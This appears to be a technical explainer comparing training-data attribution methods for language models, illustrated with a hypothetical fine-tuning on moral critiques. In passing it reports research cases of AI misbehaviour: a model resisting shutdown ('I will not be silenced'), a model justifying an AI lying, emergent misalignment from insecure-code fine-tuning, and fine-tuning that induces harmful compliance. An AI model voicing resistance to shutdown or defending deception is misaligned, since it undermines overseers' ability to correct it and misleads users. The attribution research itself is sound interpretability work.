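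Retraining takes a lot of compute even when the models are small. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, and its retraining check alone took about 5,700 GPU hours. Fine-tuning on 1,000 short critiques would take much less compute per run, so computing an LDS for the promise example is realistic.

A high LDS would not show that the predicted values are accurate, because LDS compares only ranks. For example, the one-parameter model's targets form six subsets of two, and the influence scores rank all six fits correctly, for a perfect LDS of 1. Yet for the subset containing 0.2 and 0.4, they predict a fit of 0.425 when the true fit is 0.3.

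The subsets are also random, so a draw of 500 of the 1,000 critiques will nearly always include between 130 and 170 of the 300 that argue from reliance. The LDS would measure how well the scores predict the effect of having a few more or a few fewer of these. To find out whether support would fall back towards 0.40 without the 300, developers would have to train the model on the other 700.

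## What other attribution methods are there, and which of them scale?

Influence functions need an approximate inverse of a very large curvature matrix, and their scores describe small changes to a finished model. Other methods avoid the matrix, follow the training run step by step, or use models trained on parts of the data. Most of them trace a single output, such as one sentence condemning a broken promise, back to the training data. Concept Influence, published in 2026, instead traces a direction in the model's internal activity, which suits a moral stance better.

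### Comparing gradients

TracIn comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020). It starts from a single training step. A step on example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so it changes the query $f$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla f^\top\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Adding these changes over the whole run would give the example's total contribution. Developers keep only some checkpoints, so TracIn approximates the sum:

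$$\text{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_s \eta_s \Delta_s\, \nabla f(\theta_s)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

Here $\theta_s$ is a saved checkpoint, $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at that point, and $\Delta_s$ is the number of steps the checkpoint represents. Computing the score doesn't require inverting a Hessian. A critique that changed the model's view of promises early in training can also score highly, even if later critiques made it redundant.

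Gradients make attribution hard to scale. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, in this case 130 million. At two bytes per number, the gradient of one critique takes up 260 megabytes, so 1,000 critiques would need 260 gigabytes for each checkpoint. Yu and colleagues processed documents in turn without storing their gradients, and TracIn with eight checkpoints took about 5.5 GPU hours per 1,000 documents.

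TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. A few thousand numbers are enough to preserve the dot products between gradients approximately. TRAK then treats the network as a linear model of these numbers and applies the influence formula there, where the matrix to invert is small:

$$\tau(z) = (1-\bar p_z)\;\phi_f^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z.$$

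The $\phi$ are compressed gradients, $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples, and $\bar p_z$ is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of $z$. With each gradient compressed to 4,000 numbers, TRAK took about half a GPU hour per 1,000 documents.

TrackStar compresses the gradients layer by layer, corrects for directions in which gradients are usually large, and scales each one to length 1. The ranking then depends only on a gradient's direction, so a strange example can't rank high just because its gradient is huge. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of pre-training text.

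A method can handle that much text and still rank it inaccurately. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested TrackStar on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. They took one training step on the top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the query changed. The average change was 3.9%, compared with 1.6% for a random passage and 159% for the top match from BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. Their own method trains one copy of the model briefly towards the query and another briefly away from it, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Its top-ranked passage changed the probability by 134%, and the method needs no gradients for the training passages. But it ranks by the absolute size of the difference, so it doesn't distinguish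 critiques that raised support for a judgment from critiques that lowered it.

### Following the training run

TracIn adds up the immediate effects of training steps but ignores how later steps change those effects. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at 0 and trains twice on the target 1 with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step takes it to 0.5 and the second to 0.75, so TracIn credits the first step with 0.5 and the second with 0.25. Without the first step, though, the second would have taken the model from 0 to 0.5, making up for half of the missing step's effect. The first step therefore added only 0.25 to the final result.

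MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, takes this into account by differentiating through the whole run. Write $H_k$ for the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$. A small change in the weights before step $k$ comes out of that step multiplied by $I - \eta H_k$. The calculation starts from the gradient of the query at the end of training, $g_T = \nabla f(\theta_T)$, and goes backwards:

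$$g_k = (I - \eta H_k)\,g_{k+1}.$$

For plain gradient descent, the influence of an example is then the sum of $-\tfrac{\eta}{B}\,g_{k+1}^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$ over the steps that used it, where $B$ is the batch size. This sum is the exact derivative of the query with respect to the example's weight, apart from rounding error. In the one-parameter case, the formula gives the correct value of 0.25 for each step.

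MAGIC needs the weights at every step, so developers must either save them all or recompute them from checkpoints, using the same batches in the same order. One backward pass takes as much compute as several training runs, but it scores every training example for one query. Thousands of queries would therefore take a lot of compute, but the method is practical for a single stance shift and a short fine-tuning run on 1,000 critiques. The derivative is specific to one run, however, so another seed could give different scores.

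SOURCE, the method of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, is a cheaper compromise. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, a segment of $\Delta$ steps multiplies an example's gradient by

$$F(\mu) = \frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^{\Delta}}{\mu}.$$

If the direction is nearly flat, this weight is close to $\eta\Delta$, which TracIn uses. If the direction is sharply curved and the segment is long, the weight is close to $1/\mu$, as in an influence function. For example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and 125 steps, $\eta\Delta$ is 0.125. A curvature of 0.1 then gives a weight of 0.124, close to $\eta\Delta$, while a curvature of 100 gives 0.01, which is $1/\mu$. SOURCE behaves like an influence function only in directions where training had time to converge, and it needs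 no damping in the flat ones. In timings by Yu and colleagues, it took about 4.3 GPU hours per 1,000 documents. They used eight checkpoints and compressed gradients, and left out the effect of later segments on earlier ones.

### Sampling nearby models

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2026) replaces the inverse Hessian with a set of slightly different models. Suppose we draw weights at random, with a probability that falls as their total training loss rises. If $z$ counts slightly more in that total, the average value of the query changes at the rate

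$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_z} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\theta),\,L(z,\theta)\big).$$

A critique promotes the new judgment if models that fit the critique better also tend to support the judgment more. This covariance gives the same answer as the inverse Hessian when the loss is shaped like a simple bowl, and it is also well defined when the loss has flat directions.

The sampler takes noisy training steps from the finished weights, with a penalty that keeps it close to those weights. At each stop, it records the query and the loss on every candidate example. For 1,000 critiques and 500 stops, this takes 500,000 loss evaluations but doesn't require storing candidate gradients. The paper reports that the method scales to models with billions of parameters.

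The covariance needs only the value of $f$, so a stance score from sampled answers and a classifier could in principle serve as the query without a differentiable substitute. However, the model would have to answer all the questions again at each sampled point, and noise is a problem because the differences in stance score between neighbouring models might be smaller than the sampling error. The sampled points also lie around the finished model, so the attribution scores give little information about the order in which it learned.

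### Learning from subsets of the data

*Datamodels* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) takes the retraining runs that other researchers use as a check and turns them into the method itself. It trains many models on random subsets and fits a regression that predicts the query from the examples in each subset:

$$f(\theta(S')) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i.$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the average effect of including example $i$. Because each subset combines the example with different others, the average includes some interactions that a derivative misses. But estimating 1,000 separate coefficients takes many training runs, and the original experiments used small image classifiers. For the promise example, developers could sort the critiques into ten groups by the main consideration they raise. A hundred short runs might then give a usable estimate for each group.

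Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to get similar information without retraining. STRIDE leaves the model frozen and learns a small correction for each of $K$ overlapping subsets of the training data. If $o_x$ are the model's output scores for a text $x$ and $h_x$ its activations at one layer, the corrected scores for subset $k$ are

$$\tilde o_k(x) = o_x + B(h_x)\,a_k.$$

All the subsets share the small network $B$, and each has its own matrix $a_k$. Training makes each correction improve the predictions on its own subset while changing other predictions as little as possible. Another loss term encourages the subsets' effects to be additive.

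To trace a query, STRIDE applies every correction and records the resulting changes in loss, $y$. It then looks for a short list of training examples that accounts for them:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \tfrac12\lVert y - Mw\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The matrix $M$ records which examples belong to which subsets. The last term pushes most of the weights $w$ to zero, so there can be far fewer subsets than examples. Dagli and colleagues calculate that if about 50 of 11.4 million examples mattered, they would need on the order of 617 subsets, and they used 1,000. This reduction disappears if many examples matter. With 300 influential critiques out of 1,000, the same calculation gives 361 subsets, and a constant factor could raise that number.

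On models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE finished in 9.9 hours on one GPU, about five times faster than LoGra, another method that compresses gradients. Its linear datamodeling scores were the best in the comparison but ranged only from 0.16 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Its scores were higher on some fine-tuning datasets, reaching 0.40 on one about the safety of a model's answers. Dagli and colleagues describe the corrections as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but their training objective uses only the frozen model and the text of each subset. These modest scores are therefore the evidence that STRIDE predicts real retraining.

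Dagli and colleagues also applied STRIDE to a 32-billion-parameter model. When asked to justify an AI lying, the model defended the lie as a way to protect privacy. STRIDE traced this answer to journalism about sentient AI and policy text about data rights. They conclude that models assemble moral frameworks from separate narratives in their training data. This is plausible, but no one removed those texts and retrained the model to see whether the justification changed.

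A second case gives more reason for caution. A 7-billion-parameter model completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "I will not be silenced". The text STRIDE ranked highest advised federal contractors on what to do during a US government shutdown. The word "shutdown" links the two more obviously than any shared attitude does.

### Comparing internal representations

The fastest methods compare activations instead of estimating the effects of training. They run the query and each training example through the model, take the activations at some layer, and rank the examples by the cosine similarity between their activations and the query's. For 500 documents, this took Yu and colleagues two or three minutes, compared with about three hours for EK-FAC influence functions.

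Representation similarity was fast but inaccurate in their tests. They taught the model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact, and then checked how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. Representation similarity found 10% of them, and none when they added decoys worded like the queries but about something else.

AirRep, a learned version of the idea, trains a separate encoder to predict influence. It scored 0.46 on Dagli and colleagues' safety dataset, beating STRIDE. But in another test, they mixed copies of mathematics problems into a model's training data, and the model memorised only some of them. AirRep retrieved 90% of the memorised copies and 94% of the others, so it was finding matching text whether or not training on that text had affected the model. Similarly, a critique may resemble the model's new answers about promises without having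 helped to produce them.

### Concept Influence

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the influence function but changes the query. A model's activations at a given layer are a list of numbers, and a direction $v$ in the space of such lists can correspond to a trait, such as flattery or malice. One way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations on answers without the trait from those on answers with it. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

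The strength of the trait on a test text $x$ is the projection of its activations onto the direction, $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x;\theta)$. Concept Influence puts this in place of the usual output:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

With the minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues omit, a positive score means that extra weight on $z$ strengthens the trait. An ordinary influence function would trace every word of an answer about a broken promise to training examples, while Concept Influence traces only how far the answer points in the chosen direction. Averaging over several answers makes the result depend less on any one. If a direction tracked support for the judgment that breaking the promise was wrong, the average projection onto it could replace the stance score, which has no simple gradient.

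#### Cheaper approximations

Two simpler methods follow from the formula if we discard parts of it. Let $J_x$ and $J_z$ be the matrices that describe how the activations on the test text and the training example change with the weights. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta f_v(x) = J_x^\top v$ and $\nabla_\theta L(z) = J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z)$. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_x J_z^\top\, \nabla_a L(z).$$

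Replacing $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity too leaves $-v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$. The negative gradient points towards activations that would make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and on the response $y'$ that the model would have written itself:

$$I_v(z) \approx v^\top\big[a(x_z,y) - a(x_z,y')\big].$$

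This is *projection difference*, a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dropping the second term gives $v^\top a(x_z,y)$, a linear probe that Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. They describe both methods as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, although the step from the gradient to a difference in activations is more of a heuristic than a derivation. Neither score depends on the test text, which entered only through $J_x$, so each method gives a critique the same score whichever moral question we ask.

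If the earlier checkpoint wrote the critiques without special instructions or selection, $y$ and $y'$ are two samples from the same model, so the average projection difference is zero. Vector Filter might still give these critiques high scores, even though the model had little to learn from them. The projection difference is informative only if the critiques were made to differ from the model's ordinary output, for example by including a constitution in the instructions or filtering the results.

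#### Retraining tests

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: politically charged opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each dataset were sound and half were bad, such as code with security holes or mathematics with errors. A language model then rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were from 0 to 100.

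Kowal and colleagues ranked the training examples, retrained without the most influential ones, and also retrained on those alone. Removing the top examples substantially lowered the evil score on every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a worse model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference and Vector Filter were competitive for opinions and medical advice, which resemble the questions used to measure evil. They were much less reliable for mathematics, where Vector Filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. When the trait was sycophancy, projection difference performed best on two of the datasets.

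The researchers also grouped the training examples by their sparse-autoencoder features to see what kinds of content each method picked out. One answer by the fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The ordinary influence function attributed this answer to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence attributed it to groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, and nearly all of that influence came from bad examples.

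Concept Influence is about as slow as an ordinary influence function. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with the influence function, not counting the time needed to estimate the curvature. Vector Filter took 57 seconds, making it more than 20 times faster than either. Projection difference took 142 seconds, mostly because the model had to write its own response to every prompt.

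On a collection of real conversations, Vector Filter worked best and used the least compute. Full fine-tuning raised another Qwen model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

#### If the direction mixes stance with tone

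Suppose we compute a direction for "breaking the promise was wrong" from answers that condemn the act and answers that excuse it. If the condemnations are also sterner, the direction will partly measure sternness. Let $s$ be a pure stance direction and $t$ a pure tone direction at right angles to it, and suppose we have found $v = 0.8s + 0.6t$. The influence formula is linear in $v$, so

$$I_v(z) = 0.8\,I_s(z) + 0.6\,I_t(z).$$

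A stern critique with a weak argument might have an influence of 0.1 on stance and 0.5 on tone, for a total of 0.38. A mild critique with an influence of 0.4 on stance and none on tone has a total of 0.32. The first ranks higher, although the second moved the stance four times as far. If we knew the tone direction $t$, we could subtract the tone component from $v$, but this would also remove some of the stance if the stance and tone directions were not at right angles. It is safer to compute $v$ from answers that differ in verdict but are equally stern.

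The retraining tests would not necessarily have exposed such a mixture. In the opinions dataset, the sound answers say that an AI has no personal opinions and present several views, while the bad ones make confident accusations and invent statistics. A direction that captured only confidence would separate the two halves well. In the mathematics dataset, the sound and bad answers are written in much the same way, and the simple projections performed worst on it. Kowal and colleagues attribute this to the distance between mathematics and the evil trait. That explanation is reasonable, but a partial reliance on tone would also fit the result.

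Even a perfectly pure stance direction would not show whether a critique's argument or its tone had caused the change in stance.

### Which choices matter most

Yu and colleagues found that the choice among gradient methods can matter less than two details that most researchers leave at their defaults. One is the loss used to compute the gradients. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, is $-\log p$ for a token with probability $p$. The alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

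$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}.$$

With cross-entropy, a token that the model has learned to predict well therefore contributes almost nothing to the score. If the finished model gives the decisive word "wrong" at the end of a critique a probability of 0.99, the word's factor is 0.01. An incidental name with a probability of 0.2 has a factor of 0.8 and counts 80 times as much, other things being equal.

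Results also depend on how a method combines token scores into a document score. The usual approach is to average them, but this mixes a few relevant tokens with hundreds of irrelevant ones and favours short documents. In one set of tests with short decoys, a plain gradient dot product with log-odds found 5% of the right documents when it averaged token scores and 85% when it summed them. Yu and colleagues recommend averaging only the ten or so highest-scoring tokens.

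They tested these changes on the invented facts. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents and TRAK found 88%. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, the figures fell to 45% and 7%. This drop is worrying for the promise example, because 300 critiques in it make the same point. Using log-odds and the top ten tokens together improved the average result by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

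Retraining confirmed the benefit of the new loss, log-odds. On an existing benchmark of factual knowledge, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, using log-odds and selecting the top tokens together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, so the new loss appears to be the more dependable improvement.

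The changes helped less when the model had to learn a rule and apply it to new cases, which is closer to moral judgment than recalling a fact. EK-FAC's average rose from 19% to 55%, while BM25 found every document because the rules and queries shared distinctive words. The new loss also gave the most credit to words that matched the answer, which in a moral critique would be the words of the verdict. The method might therefore be better at finding critiques that condemn the broken promise, but no better at showing whether their reasons had any effect.

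### Cost and scale

In the table, GPU hours are the additional time that Yu and colleagues measured per 1,000 documents on an A100 graphics processor, with 200 queries and two versions of the loss. TrackStar's figure comes from a run shared with three similar methods. The times for Concept Influence and its approximations were measured on 1,000 examples in Kowal and colleagues' set-up, so they are not directly comparable with the GPU hours. The last column covers only attribution, not any retraining to check it.

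| Method | What it estimates | Cost | Demonstrated scale | Needs saved checkpoints or training order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | Effect of slightly reweighting an example in the finished model | 7.7 GPU hours | 52 billion parameters | Neither |
| TracIn | Sum of an example's immediate effects during training | 5.5 GPU hours | 4 billion parameters, 5,000 documents | Checkpoints |
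| TRAK | Influence in a compressed linear model | 0.5 GPU hours | 4 billion parameters, 5,000 documents | Neither |
| TrackStar | Similarity in direction between corrected gradients | 1.5 GPU hours | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | Neither |
| SOURCE | Effect of reweighting, followed through segments of training | 4.3 GPU hours | 4 billion parameters, 5,000 documents | Checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative for one training run | Several training runs per query | Fine-tuning at about 2 billion parameters | Both |
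| Bayesian influence function | Covariance of query and example loss among nearby models | One loss evaluation per example per sampled model | Billions of parameters | Neither |
| Datamodels | Average effect of including an example | Hundreds of training runs or more | Small image classifiers | Neither |
| STRIDE | Effect inferred from simulated training on subsets | 9.9 hours for the 1.38-billion-parameter model | 1.38 billion parameters with retraining checks, 32 billion without | Neither |
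| Representation similarity | Likeness of activations, with no estimate of training effect | Minutes | 4 billion parameters, 5,000 documents | Neither |
| Concept Influence | Effect of reweighting on a direction in the activations | 20 minutes, plus curvature | 8 billion parameters | Neither |
| Projection difference | How far an example differs from the model's own response along a direction | 2.4 minutes | 8 billion parameters | Neither |
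| Vector Filter | How strongly an example activates a direction | 1 minute | 8 billion parameters | Neither |

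## Why do attribution scores go wrong on large language models?

Several attribution methods can score 1,000 critiques on a model with billions of parameters within hours, but the scores may be wrong. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of the influence function on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. All three did badly on most tasks, although the test itself may have caused some of the failures.

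### A search for 20 harmful examples

Li and colleagues took 20 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on identity theft, and had a small model with no safety training answer them. They mixed the resulting examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones and fine-tuned the chat models on each mixture with LoRA. The original Llama model complied with 0.24% of a separate set of harmful requests. This rose to 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and to 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture.

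Each method then ranked the training examples for the fine-tuned model's harmful answers. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for the Llama model was one of the 20 harmful ones. LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian step by step, and DataInf uses a shortcut that suits LoRA. The last row shows the rate expected from random guessing.

| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
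|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Random guess | 50% | 25% | 8% |

With 8% harmful data, all three influence methods did worse than chance. Random noise would have scored near chance, so something must have pushed harmless examples to the top. For an answer about insider trading, the top-ranked examples were about recycling paper and linear regression. A few harmless examples may have had very large gradients, which would make them rank high for almost any query. On Mistral, the influence methods scored between 10.0% and 21.2%, slightly better than chance, while representation similarity scored 96.0%.

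Representation similarity was less effective at finding the whole set. On Llama, only 51% of its top 20 examples were harmful, and on Mistral only 16%, compared with 10% to 14% for the influence methods. A method that reliably finds one relevant critique could therefore still miss most of the others.

The influence methods were also often poor at matching test sentences to training examples of the same kind. On tasks that transformed a sentence, such as reversing its words, they scored 14% to 39% on Llama, while representation similarity scored 100%. But on simple arithmetic problems, all the methods scored at least 98%.

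### Possible causes

Li and colleagues blame part of the failure on damping, the small number $\lambda$ that makes the curvature matrix invertible. A fine-tuned language model has little curvature in most directions, so they argue that

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I.$$

The inverse Hessian would then rescale every gradient equally, leaving only a gradient dot product. In most of their tests, LiSSA and the dot product did give nearly identical results.

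But the approximation holds only in directions where the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$. With a damping of $\lambda = 0.1$, the inverse in a direction with curvature 0.001 is $1/0.101 \approx 9.9$, close to $1/\lambda = 10$, but in a direction with curvature 1 it is only 0.91. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the gradients of the training examples lie entirely in directions that have some curvature, so the many flat directions are largely irrelevant. LiSSA may have resembled the dot product simply because it starts from the plain gradient and was run for only ten steps. The tests did not include EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used.

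Their next explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't clearly converge. Across successive checkpoints, the influence methods' accuracy was low and fluctuated, while representation similarity stayed accurate. The PBRF doesn't require convergence, so a score from an unfinished run can still be meaningful. But if the ranking of the critiques depends heavily on the checkpoint, developers have little reason to trust any one ranking.

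Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental explanation to be that changes in a model's weights do not track changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved its weights the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply.

However, an influence score depends on the direction the weights move as well as the distance. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, almost exactly $\sqrt{0.13^2+0.13^2}$, so their weights had moved in nearly perpendicular directions, and it is unsurprising that they behaved differently. A better argument for their view is that the models trained on harmful and mixed data had also moved in nearly perpendicular directions, yet complied equally often. Very different weight changes can evidently produce the same behaviour, and a gradient taken at one of the resulting models may give little information about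 the others.

### What counted as a correct answer

Li and colleagues assumed that the true causes of a harmful answer were the harmful training examples. This is reasonable for the 20 examples as a group, because the model stayed safe without them. But no one removed individual examples to see which had produced a particular answer.

The assumption is weaker for the other tasks. A model that learns to label sentences by emotion learns what counts as "sad" partly from sentences labelled "angry" or "fearful", because these show where the category ends. The test counts these examples as wrong answers. It also favours representation similarity, which picks out examples of the same kind whether or not they affected the model. That method did badly when Yu and colleagues tested it against known causes.

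In one partial check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. The examples selected by representation similarity produced models that did better on the emotion and sentence tasks. This shows that those examples were useful for training, but a set that covers every category well would be useful even if other examples had caused the original model's answers.

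*Under the Influence* describes a more careful test. It filtered sentences with a particular grammatical pattern out of the training data and trained a second model without them. It kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which showed that the filtered sentences mattered. With the best method for each pattern, between 30% and 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Influence functions therefore find real causes far more often than the harmful-data test suggests, but they still miss many.

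Some of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Others seem to have ranked highly because of the scoring formula. When the query was a fact, 22% of the top-ranked sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", had no proper verb. The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

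### Seeds and training order

Training the same model twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured the difference in image classifiers. After one pass through the data, test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points. After 64 passes it was 0.16 points, and varying any single source of randomness, such as the initial weights, produced nearly all of that variation. Developers who always start from the same checkpoint therefore can't assume the noise is gone if the order of the examples still varies.

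These figures don't carry over directly to a language model's moral stance. But suppose that support for the judgment about promises varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average critique contributes only 0.00022 to the rise of 0.22. To measure the effect of one such critique, developers could train once with it and once without it. The difference between the two runs would have a standard deviation of

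$$\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2} \approx 0.014,$$

about 64 times the effect. The measured effect would have the right sign only about 50.6% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. For the effect to be twice its standard error, they would need about 16,500 runs with the critique and as many without it. Even if the standard deviation were only 0.0016, they would need more than 400 of each. Asking more questions about promises would not help, because the noise comes from training.

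*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found this problem in experiments that left examples out of training. It calculated p-values, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large if the true effect were zero. In one comparison on images of digits, the p-value was 0.025 for a small network and 0.786 in another case, where the effect was indistinguishable from noise. Larger models tended to be noisier, and individual examples mattered less in larger datasets.

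The estimated scores also vary between training runs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared pairs of runs and found the scores very sensitive to the seed, the order of the data and the batch size. When developers score the critiques on one run and then retrain with a new seed, removing the top-ranked critiques may do nothing if the scores depended on the first seed.

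*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes comparing results across many seeds, which can also reveal whether a training document changes how much the results vary. For example, a critique might leave average support at 0.62 while making some runs much more condemning and others much less. An attribution method that measured only changes in the average would give that critique a score of zero.

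### Errors along the training run

Methods that follow the training run avoid seed noise by explaining a single run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked how well these methods do this. To find an example's true effect, the researchers left it out of one training step and replayed the remaining steps with the same batches.

The largest correctable error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most of these methods assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which a gradient twice as large moves the weights twice as far. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, it updates each weight by

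$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of weight decay and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the gradient for some weight in the first batch is 1.0, and one critique contributes 0.5 of it. Under SGD, removing the critique would halve the step. On AdamW's first step, the corrected averages are just the gradient and its square, so the fraction is $1.0/1.0$ with the critique and $0.5/0.5$ without it, and the step is the same size either way. The critique's gradient also stays in the running averages and affects later steps.

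Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that accounts for AdamW. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on instructions.

| Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even with the right optimiser, the correlation was modest unless the learning rate was very low. The formula uses a linear approximation for each step, so larger steps produce larger errors, which accumulate until the end of training. In small image networks, the ranking of scores was almost perfect for examples in the last few steps but much worse for early examples. In the promise example, the scores would be least reliable for the first critiques the model saw, which are the ones that following the training run should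 help us understand.

Developers could get better scores by using a lower learning rate, but they would then be explaining a different training run. Deng and colleagues derived a more practical option, an error estimate that needs no retraining. In the image networks, its rank correlation with the true size of the errors was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could flag the critiques whose scores are least reliable. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, which also uses a derivative to predict the effect of removing an example.

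### Influence that changes during training

An example can also help a model at one point in training and hinder it at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern, so the reversal was not just an artifact of the influence estimate.

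Their explanation builds on the Bayesian influence function, which uses the covariance between losses in a set of nearby models. During a transition, some of these models are still in the earlier stage and some are in the later one. If a fraction $p$ are in the earlier stage, the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j \mid \text{stage})\big] + p(1-p)\,d_i d_j.$$

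Here $d_i$ is the difference in average loss on example $i$ between the two stages. The last term is largest at $p = 0.5$, where $p(1-p) = 0.25$, and falls to less than a fifth of that at $p = 0.95$. Influence can therefore rise sharply during a transition, or change sign if $d_i$ and $d_j$ have opposite signs.

Lee and colleagues found similar reversals in Pythia language models. Very early in training, learning about opening brackets helped the models learn about closing brackets, and vice versa. As the models learned to tell the two apart, learning about one began to interfere with learning about the other.

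A method that adds up an example's effects over the run can hide such a reversal. If a critique raised support by 0.004 early in training and lowered it by 0.004 later, its total would be zero. That could be a correct estimate of its overall effect, but it would not show that the critique had changed the model's stance twice. For example, a critique about reliance might first make the model condemn all broken promises, then teach it to excuse those that nobody had relied on. This is speculation, since the experiments studied a toy network and simple features of text, and the models learned from scratch. A short fine-tuning run on 1,000 critiques may not have distinct stages.

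### Effects that do not add up

The figure of 0.00022 is only the total divided by the number of critiques. The effect of removing one critique could be much smaller. Suppose that only the 300 critiques about reliance matter, and that support after training on $n$ of them is

$$s(n) = 0.40 + 0.22\,\big(1-e^{-n/50}\big).$$

The first few dozen of the 300 critiques have a large effect, and the rest add little because the model has already learned the point. Removing one of the 300 would lower support by about 0.000011. Multiplying that by 300 gives 0.0033, but removing all 300 would lower support by almost 0.22, about 66 times as much. An influence function estimates the slope at $n = 300$, so even a perfect estimate would make these critiques look as if they hardly mattered.

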